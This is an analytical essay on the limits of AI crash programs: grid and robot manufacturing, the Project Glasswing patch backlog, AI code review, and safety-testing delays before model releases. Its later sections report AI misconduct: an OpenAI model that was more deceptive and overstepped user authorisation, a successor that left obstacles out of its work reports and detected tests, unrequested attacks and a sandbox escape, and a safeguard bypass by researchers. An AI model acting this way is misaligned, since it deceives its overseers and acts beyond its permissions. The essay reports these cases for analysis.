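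The power line project in Virginia and West Virginia will add about 290 megawatts of capacity by fitting better wires to existing lines and measuring in real time how much current they can safely carry. The U.S. Department of Energy says this is one to four years faster than an ordinary upgrade, but its *Energy Department Announces Virginia and West Virginia Transmission Project* (2026) still lists a duration of 48 months. North American grid planners expect peak summer demand to grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, more than 700 times what this project will add.

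A separate $375 million program funds grid equipment manufacturing. Officials opened its first call for proposals, worth $237 million, on 30 October 2026. Legal 500's *DOE Opens $237 Million Funding Opportunity For Grid Equipment Supply Chains* (2026) reports that applications are due in February 2027 and that the department expects to make awards that September, 17 months after the determination. Suppliers of new materials and parts then have up to a year to prepare and three more to expand production. OSRD often let researchers start before anyone had signed a contract. Building a factory costs more than most research, so some extra care is reasonable, but an emergency program could save much of those 17 months.

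Another order could make the shortage worse. On 26 August Trump gave the energy department power to block some foreign-made grid equipment on security grounds, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Bulk-Power System Executive Order*. The order does not ban all imports, but losing a major foreign supplier would lengthen the wait for power transformers. Wood Mackenzie estimated that the supply of transformers in 2025 was already about 30 percent short of American demand.

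The slow progress since April is weak evidence of what the Act could do in a real crash program, because $1 billion is less than a tenth of what Operation Warp Speed had committed by the end of 2020. The Defense Department has asked for $30.4 billion under the Act for fiscal year 2027, nearly 100 times what Congress provided for 2026. If Congress approved that and a large share went to the grid, building factories would probably become the main delay.

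### Robots

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers worldwide made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, mostly for research and marketing. They consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and buyers had almost unlimited money. Manufacturers would first have to build factories, which in China takes 6 to 9 months at best and more often 10 to 12. In most Western countries, where a new factory takes much longer, companies would do better to refit car plants.

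To make 10 million humanoids a year, companies would need roughly 110 million square feet of factory space, or about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, and 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Most of the jobs don't require advanced skills, so companies could train people while building the factories.

The scarcest parts are precision reducers, sets of gears that turn a motor's speed into enough force to move a limb. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid needs six planetary reducers, which suit joints that carry a lot of weight. The world makes about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 robots. Each robot also needs four cycloidal reducers, and factories make 2 million of those a year, which is enough for the same number of robots. This assumes that no other industry gets any. More dexterous robots would need more parts. Tesla's latest design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if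 other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more.

Reducer suppliers could expand fairly easily, because reducers need much less precision than chips and no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise output 10- to 30-fold. If the surge came at the end of 2027, they think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, 5 to 10 million plausible, and more than 15 million unlikely without unusual luck. Using only growth rates from past emergencies would give 10 to 30 million, but they lower the forecast to allow for building factories and expanding the supply of reducers.

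Three million robots working nonstop would put in as many hours as about 13 million people working 2,000 hours a year. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025 could already do the work of 65 million to 650 million people at computers, by the rough estimates for coding agents. So AI could probably take over far more office work than manual work in the first years of an emergency.

### An economy that builds its own machines

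In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder asks how fast the whole economy could grow if robots and AI did all the work. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines could make more machines. Binder starts from US government tables that list what each of 398 industries buys from the others, then adds how much equipment each industry needs and how quickly that equipment wears out.

The calculation is easier to follow with a single industry. Suppose that each dollar of output uses up materials worth a, and that producing a dollar's worth a year takes equipment worth k, of which a share d wears out annually. If nobody consumes anything, all the remaining output can go into new equipment, and the growth rate is

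g = (1 − a − dk) / k.

With a = 0.4, k = 1 and d = 0.1, g is 0.5 a year, so output doubles every 1.4 years (ln 2 / 0.5).

Construction delays slow this down. A factory that takes a year to build ties up its materials for about six months on average, because builders add them gradually. In a fast-growing economy those materials could have produced a lot elsewhere in that time. If L is the average delay, equipment in effect costs e^(gL) times as much, and

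g = (1 − a − dk) / (k e^(gL)).

With L at half a year, g falls to about 0.41 and the doubling time rises to 1.7 years.

Binder does a similar calculation for all the industries together and finds the mix of them that grows fastest. These are his results with every plant staffed around the clock, as in a wartime mobilization. Each row adds one more cost or delay:

| What the calculation includes | Growth rate a year | Doubling time, years |
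|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The 1.2-year figure assumes an average delay of six months for buildings, which corresponds to a year of construction. Longer delays slow growth only moderately. In a version without the extra mining and energy costs, raising this average delay from six months to two years cuts the growth rate from 0.66 to 0.48, so the economy would still double in less than 18 months.

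But an economy can grow this fast only once it has the right mix of industries, and today's economy makes far too few machines. Machinery is about 1 percent of American output now and would be about 17 percent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. If total output stayed the same, the machinery industry would have to double four times to reach that share. Binder finds the whole transition takes several years. American planners faced a smaller version of this problem in 1940, when they needed machine tools before they could equip weapons factories.

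### How much faster with advanced AI?

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, predicts that growth would keep accelerating. At first, AI would direct human workers, for example through phones that monitor their work and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar think this might raise physical output about tenfold. Their estimate combines a doubling from better workers, a tripling from better-run companies and another doubling as office workers move to manual jobs.

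That is probably too optimistic. The best companies often have better equipment as well as better managers, just as the more productive Liberty yards tended to have more cranes. An AI can't provide that equipment by giving advice. Adding workers also does little for a plant whose machines already run day and night.

Next, robots would replace the workers and start building more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year. One of their methods uses the output of American manufacturers, who in 2022 produced about half as much value as their factories and equipment were worth. That suggests a doubling time of two years. They shorten this to a year or less because they expect AI to run factories two to four times as productively, an assumption nobody has yet tested.

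Davidson and Hadshar also expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, as robots become cheaper to make. Suppose the rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three would take a year each, the next three six months each and the next three three months each. After five years and three months there would be 512 times as many robots, compared with about 38 times as many at a constant growth rate. But the two forecasts would be identical for the first three years, so a government planning for a crisis of two or three years should care much more about how long the first doubling takes than about the later acceleration. Davidson and Hadshar think robots might eventually double in days or weeks, by analogy with fruit flies and rats, but they call their work a rough research note.

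Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has compared a program to build robots with the conversion of American car plants in the Second World War, and he expects a superintelligent AI to do better. The comparison is useful for refitting buildings and retraining suppliers, but most of the complete weapons came from new factories such as Ford's Willow Run. Better management might have prevented many of the problems at Willow Run, but Ford would still have had to build and equip the plant.

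In Denain and Rivière's scenario, humanoid production grows from about 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to between 1.5 and 3 million three years later. That means it doubles every 9 to 12 months, slightly faster than the economy in Binder's forecast. The forecasts are less alike than these rates make them look, because a single product can grow by taking steel, workers and electricity from the rest of the economy, as Soviet tank production did in 1942, but a whole economy can't grow that way.

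Most of the disagreement comes from different starting points. Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers and managers run the expansion, starting with today's factories. Binder's fastest growth comes after machines can do every job and the economy has the right mix of industries. Davidson and Hadshar also start their robot doublings from near-complete automation. Reaching either point requires building enough robots to replace construction workers, miners and electricians, and Denain and Rivière's limits on factories and reducers apply until then.

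Testing is a problem for all of these forecasts. Binder assumes no new technology beyond what automation needs, which avoids most of the kinds of faults that slowed the petroleum butadiene plants. But the humanoid robots in his forecast must work reliably in mines and steelworks, and some of their defects will appear only when they are used there. Davidson and Hadshar's forecast depends on a series of improved robots and factories, each of which could have new faults.

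Binder calculates that poorer metal ores would reduce the annual growth rate by only about 0.02. However, he treats poorer deposits as needing more equipment and doesn't account separately for the time it takes to open a mine. New mines often take more than a decade, though much of that is spent on exploration and permits. Oil is a greater problem, because building enough equipment to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining reserves. With only solar power and batteries, his estimate of the growth rate before delays falls from 0.79 to 0.45.

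Advanced AI could probably save the most construction time by planning better and finding substitutes. It could analyse every project in the country as carefully as Kelley and Walker's team analysed one chemical plant. It might also redesign a data centre to use smaller turbines, much as the designers of the Liberty ship chose an engine that ordinary workshops could build. Binder cites factories built in under a year, as do Davidson and Hadshar, which suggests that ordinary construction could be much faster. Chip plants and turbine factories have less room to speed up because they depend on machines that few companies know how to make.

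The fastest forecasts also depend on how much consumption people would give up. Letting people consume part of the output nearly halves Binder's growth rate, from 0.59 to 0.32. Mark Harrison doubts that the Soviet government could have sustained its wartime cuts in consumption much longer. A country with abundant robots would have more output to share, but in the first years most of the robots would be building other machines.

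## When people and organisations cannot keep up with the AI

An AI that finds flaws in software needs no robots or new factories, and it can run on chips companies have already installed. But people still have to check what it finds, repair the faulty programs and install the repairs. Checking and repair are complementary inputs, which an invention needs before it is useful, as radar needed operators and a reporting network. In 2026 an urgent project run by Anthropic ran short of both checking and repair.

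### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company would not release it to the public. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Many competitors would probably have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

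By 22 May Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had repaired, but some repairs were quick. Mozilla, which employs people to maintain its Firefox browser, fixed 271 flaws in a single version, and most copies of Firefox update themselves.

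Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic ran a separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects and published a count for each stage. The May figures below come from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026). Both sets cover flaws of all severities and exclude the partners' 10,000.

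| Stage | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after checking | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers unchecked | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| All reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Coopersmith points out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026) that "disclosed" means only that Anthropic has reported a flaw to the maintainers. By 22 May the maintainers had patched 6 percent of the disclosed flaws. They had patched 75 of the roughly 530 severe ones (14 percent) and about 2 percent of the rest.

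The May figures came too early to judge the repairs, because Anthropic normally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw. By November, more than five months had passed since Anthropic sent the first 1,596 reports. Even if all 629 patches were for those reports, maintainers had fixed only 39 percent of them. Fewer real flaws remained open than this suggests, because some reports were wrong or duplicated others, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

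Each day between the two dates, the model added about 91 possible flaws, Anthropic reported 21 and maintainers patched 3. Anthropic knew of about 4,100 confirmed flaws that it had not reported, though some of these were already known to others. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

A patch protects users only after they install it. Some patches fix libraries built into other products, such as wolfSSL, which encrypts connections for billions of devices. Device makers have to add these patches to their own products and get them to the owners. Meanwhile, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Anthropic's dashboard does not count installations, so it cannot show whether Glasswing has reached mass deployment.

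### Could money have bought more repairs?

Evaluating one report can take hours to days, according to *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source projects. If each report took two days to evaluate and each repair took another ten, handling all 5,087 reports would take about 280 person-years and cost about $55 million at $200,000 per person-year. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of its models but only $4 million in donations to open-source organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Anthropic and six other companies had already provided $12.5 million in March to help maintainers evaluate and repair flaws, the Atlantic Council reports.

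More money for people would therefore have been a sensible at-risk investment, but it could not quickly have provided people who knew each project. An outsider can often tell whether a flaw is real, but the maintainer has to judge whether a repair will break something for users. Maintainers also have good reason to be careful about accepting help from strangers. In 2024, a volunteer who had spent about two years earning the trust of the overworked maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool, was found to have hidden a back door in it.

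Sending unchecked reports saves Anthropic time but leaves the checking to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analysed 34 by early November, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The outside firms had confirmed 94 percent of the flaws they checked, but their count included flaws that were already known and flaws that maintainers would not think worth fixing.

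Anthropic's model also tends to rate flaws as more serious than maintainers do. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) compared flaws that both had rated. The model rated 91.5 percent of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 percent. A maintainer who relied on the model's ratings would have trouble deciding what to fix first.

### Doubts about the data

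The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "very much a PR play" in *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*. In June, he wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that there was "something fishy about the data", because Anthropic reported many flaws but almost no patches and would not release the details. He also denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models.

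He was right that outsiders could not check most of the claims. But publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, so Anthropic publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each report in a public ledger. Anyone can later use the fingerprint to confirm that the company has not altered the report, but not that the flaw is real.

The ledger has problems too. In November it listed only 217 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard listed 629, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. The ledger's count had risen by only 15 since September. Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap. VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only 2 of the 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic.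 That could mean that the flaws were unimportant, or that defenders found them first.

The low number of patches is less suspicious than Schneier thought, because overloaded maintainers can explain much of it. If his claim about other models is true, the shortage of patches would be worse, because many more people could already be finding flaws at the same rate.

### From finding to fixing

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations and said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. Many partners were already using Mythos to write patches. In its disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to include a draft patch with a report when its tools have produced one. In October the company launched a scanner that open-source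 maintainers can ask to use, but they have to sort through the results themselves.

Companies repaired their own code faster than open-source projects did. In three weeks, customers of a separate Anthropic product used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes much of the difference to companies not having to go through volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The companies' flaws may also have been easier to fix, so the comparison does not show how much faster open-source repairs could become.

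Patching of the open-source flaws has sped up only a little. The dashboard listed 421 patches when Garrity checked it in early September, so maintainers had patched about 3.0 flaws a day since May. Between early September and 2 November, they patched about 3.8 a day.

### Twice as many changes in ten months

The same problem appears when AI writes code instead of searching it for flaws. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before anyone merges it. The company did not limit its developers' use of the AI tools.

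The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise was common to all developers, including those who never used AI tools. Excluding that shared rise, He and colleagues estimate that AI raised output by 46 percent. Starting to use the tools raised output by only about 12 percent, and the rest of the gain came with months of use. Better models arrived during the same months, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the new models from that of practice. Economists studying the Liberty shipyards have had the same difficulty separating the effect of practice from that of new cranes.

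Review did not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

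The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. That is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but developers would not undo a change because of a security flaw they had not noticed. Human review is also limited in open-source projects, where *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without any explicit review.

### More code than releases

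In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code written with AI tools reached users. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who had started using AI tools with similarly active ones from a year earlier. Using every generation of tools up to autonomous agents raised the number of commits (recorded changes to code) by 180 percent, projects worked on by 50 percent, and releases by 30 percent.

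Demirer and colleagues explain the drop by treating AI output and human effort as poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that more of one is useless without more of the other. A simplified version of their model has a single stage and gives the two inputs equal weight:

y = (½x^(−3) + ½h^(−3))^(−1/3),

where x is the amount of code, h is human effort on review and release, and y is finished output. All three start at 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 percent. If human effort doubled too, the limit would rise from 1.26 to 2.52. In this model, a government that had already doubled its supply of code would gain very little from more AI unless it also found more reviewers or needed less of their time.

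The number of releases measures output imperfectly, because a release with twice as many improvements still counts once. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use. But Demirer and colleagues found a further sign of delay in four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has generally risen since mid-2025, while total use of new apps in their first three months has not. Either many of the new apps are poor, or people need time to find them.

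### Do organisations set the pace?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread only as fast as people and organisations can change. A company has to learn where a model is reliable, rewrite its procedures and decide who is responsible when something goes wrong. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. On this view, a more capable model does little to speed up adoption.

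One reply is that AI can also learn to do the checking and repair. If a model can find a flaw, confirm it, write the patch and test it, the shortage of maintainers matters much less. Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied supports both sides. As Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, the company took ten months to double its output despite having no limit on its use of AI tools. But it changed one of its main safeguards quickly, with AI reviews becoming more common than human ones within months of the new target.

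AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, much as Operation Warp Speed's six vaccines all depended on the same target. Reviewing the code with a different company's model would reduce that risk, but models trained on similar data may still miss the same errors.

A company could test whether AI review is good enough without human review. It would randomly assign some pull requests to AI review alone and others to AI and human review, then count the defects and security incidents in each group for at least a year. Similar results would suggest that the human review was an avoidable delay, at least for that kind of software.

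Researchers could test whether organisations are holding AI back by tracking the flaws reported each month and measuring how long it takes for half of the affected users to install a patch. If better models cut that time sharply without any increase in the number of maintainers, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about this kind of work. Their argument would be much stronger if the models wrote good patches within hours but maintainers still took months to accept them, or users took months to install them.

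## Testing, secrecy and permission in a race or a crisis

People can benefit from a model that writes good patches only once its developer gives them access. Before release, the developer secures the model's weights against theft, adds safeguards against misuse, and tests what the model can do and whether it follows instructions. A government may want to examine it too. In 2026 these steps delayed several models by weeks. How much an emergency would shorten them depends on the kind of emergency.

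In a crisis, the AI is a remedy for a threat that many countries share, such as a pandemic, and the aim is to get it to as many users as possible. In a race, the AI gives an advantage over a rival, and the rival must not obtain it. The two call for different shortcuts:

| Step | In a crisis | In a race |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Shorten to the abilities needed and the worst dangers | Shorten, with pressure to skip |
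| Alignment tests | Shorten if people check the output, keep if the AI acts alone | Pressure to skip |
| Security of the weights | Keep for dangerous models, relax for others | Lengthen |
| Safeguards against misuse | Reduce for vetted users | Skip for the military's own use |
| Government permission | Shorten | Shorten at home, refuse abroad |
| Staged access | Widen quickly | Stop at vetted users |

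Many emergencies would be both a race and a crisis. After starting Project Glasswing, Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms to try to help defenders without helping attackers. The public got Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, and only trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer.

### Twenty-seven days for GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI promised stronger protection for the model's weights and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the company's new security rules (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

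OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). The first organisations got the model two days later, 27 days after the warning, and paying users were to follow "over the coming days", according to the launch page quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). Only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber functions. In a cyber emergency, most defenders would therefore have got the most useful part of the model last.

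The 27 days are only a rough measure of the delay, because OpenAI's posts do not give the original release date and some testing came before the warning. The company was also still dealing with an accident in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI staff said in early August that they were slowing testing while they improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company stopped some of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

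The accident shows that some security work has to come before the tests, because a model that might attack other computers must be tested in a sealed environment. A company or government could build such environments before it had a model that needed them, at the risk that they would go unused. Part of the August delay came from one-time work of this kind, so the next dangerous model might get through the same steps faster.

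Other safeguards take computing power and time every day. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference being monitored. If that held for all use, a fixed number of chips would do about 17 percent less work (1 − 1/1.2). False alarms also take time, because when the monitor flags an agent that a customer runs through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops even if the agent was doing legitimate work.

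### A model that failed its tests

OpenAI planned to release an improved model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but shelved it on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* attributes this to a trade-off. OpenAI wanted a model that would persist with hard tasks, but greater persistence made unsafe or unauthorised actions more likely.

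OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Users waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on which October date OpenAI had planned for. The extra weeks did not clearly solve the problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Thezvi, quotes OpenAI's test report, in which the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

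In a separate incident on 20 September, a research model got past its network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on a policy paper the company published in November.

Some later AI models may never be released. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays interviews in which OpenAI and Anthropic employees said that unreleased models were more capable than any before them but harder to control. Nobody knows how long it will take to find a reliable way to control such a model, so the wait before its release has no fixed length.

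### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, it received a government order barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter, which blocked the technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in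 *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the suspension prevented very little harm and most of the 19 days were avoidable. Anthropic has an interest in saying so. But even if the government was right to worry, it could have acted faster with an agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was. Anthropic and several other companies have since begun drafting one. It would be based on how much ability an attacker gains, over how many tasks, how easily the attacker can use the method and how hard the method is to discover.

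A ban on foreign users makes sense in a race, but the order would have done more damage in a crisis such as a pandemic, by cutting off foreign hospitals and laboratories that the program was supposed to help. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to consider how they would check users' nationality. Such checks could have kept Fable 5 running for Americans, but not for anyone else.

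Ten days before the suspension, President Trump had signed an order creating a less strict review. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, companies may give the government up to 30 days with a powerful new model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The Next Web reports that Trump rejected an earlier draft, which proposed 90 days, because he feared it "could dull America's edge". The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public usually gets a model only after the trusted partners do, so the whole delay can be longer than 30 days.

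Officials can test a model while its developer is still testing it, so the 30-day review can delay release by less than 30 days. If the developer needs 27 days and the government starts on the same day, the review adds three days. If officials wait for the developer to finish, it adds 30.

### More computing or more time

Most AI tests do not have the built-in waits of a vaccine trial. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company tested Astra on more than 54,000 simulated programming tasks. With enough chips, OpenAI could run nearly all of them at once, so ten times as many tasks would need ten times the computing but hardly more time.

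The number of test tasks needed depends on how rare failures have to be. If a model fails with probability r on each task, independently, the chance of seeing no failures in n tasks is (1 − r)^n, which falls to 5 percent when n is about 3/r. Even if all 54,000 tasks had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been about 1 in 18,000, or more than 500 failures a day at 10 million tasks a day. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10 million would take about 30 million tasks without a failure, and the main constraint on running that many would still be computing.

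This calculation works only if the model behaves in tests as it does in use. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Different tests can also rank models in opposite order. OpenAI set traps to see whether a model would attack the systems around a test instead of doing its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. But in simulated cyber work run by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra carried out an unrequested attack in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute had turned off OpenAI's usual safeguards and noted that Astra might have detected the simulation. More runs of either test would not show which better predicts Astra's behaviour in real work.

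Expert testing needs people as well as chips. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that outside and internal teams spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards before launch. For example, 4,000 hours of testing would take 50 full-time experts two weeks, or 100 experts one week, if a company could find that many.

Some problems appear only after an AI system has been in use for a while. Attackers invent new methods, and a flaw that an AI leaves in a program may stay hidden for months. An agent that works on a project for several weeks may fail in ways that a one-hour test can't show. Monitoring for these problems resembles the safety follow-up in a vaccine trial, but nobody has established how long it should last for AI.

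### Calls to hurry and calls to slow down

The economist Sebastien Laye is one of several writers who want a crash program for AI. In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), he proposes that the government set goals and tests, coordinate computing power and protect the laboratories from spies. The program would aim to build an AI that could do ten years of AI research in one. Laye is "certain" that it would succeed within a year. Operation Warp Speed does little to support that prediction, because its vaccine makers started with platforms that already worked, while nobody knows which steps remain before such an AI is possible.

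In *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, published in Hamiltonian Journal, Benson Pham argues that China is closing the gap and proposes a National AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most mental work. Companies would hold most seats on the consortium's board and match the government's funding. The consortium would speed up power and grid projects and pay for research that no single company would fund, including ways to test alignment. Pham models it mainly on the War Production Board, but that Board could draw on plants whose construction had begun in peacetime.

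In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and other industry leaders called for slower development. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit on the most powerful systems until people have reliable ways to control them. Slowing down is harder for a company acting alone than for all of them together. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August, Anthropic had just insisted that it had no need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

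Laye's program conflicts with Pachocki's limit because it would speed up the training of more powerful models, which the limit would hold back. But a government could limit the training of new models and still speed up the deployment of an existing, well-tested one. It could also adopt the parts of Laye's and Pham's plans that prepare tests and secure sites in advance, which would shorten later delays without making any model more powerful.

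### When to skip a test

The case for skipping tests is that delay can kill people too. Suppose a test takes T days, and each day of earlier use is worth v. There is a chance q that the test would catch a fault that would otherwise cause a loss L. Skipping the test pays if

vT > qL.

If an AI would save 100 lives a day in a pandemic, delaying it two weeks for a test would lead to 1,400 deaths. If the test has a 1 percent chance of catching a serious fault, it is worth running only if that fault would kill more than 140,000 people. Such a deadly fault is implausible in an AI that suggests drugs for chemists to check, so officials should skip the test. It is much more plausible in an AI that could help someone make a worse virus.

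In a race, each day of delay helps the rival. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a two-year head start means four times the production if an automated economy doubles every year. By the same calculation, Astra's 27 days would make a difference of about 5 percent, or about 17 percent if the important ability doubled every four months instead. That could matter against a very close rival, but governments often misjudge how close a rival is. The Americans who hurried to build the atomic bomb feared that Germany was ahead, but Germany was nowhere near building one.

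The opposite argument is that a failure would lose more time than skipping the test had saved. If a failure puts the model out of use for D days, a test lasting T days saves time when qD > T, where q is the chance that the test prevents the failure. The interruptions of 2026 were too short to justify long tests on these grounds, so the case for them depends on much worse failures. Fable 5 was out of use for 19 days. To prevent an interruption of that length, a one-week test saves time only if it has more than a 37 percent chance of working, and a 27-day test never does. If a failure killed many people, governments might ban the model for two years, and a 27-day test would then need only a 4 percent chance.

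Skipping protection for a model's weights makes little sense in a race, since one theft could end the lead. Many tests, however, can overlap with early use. A developer could first give the model to a few hundred experts who check everything it produces, and let it act on its own only after longer tests. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 on the day the order came because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. Nobody can recall weights that the public has downloaded, so even in a crisis, developers should finish the tests before publishing them.
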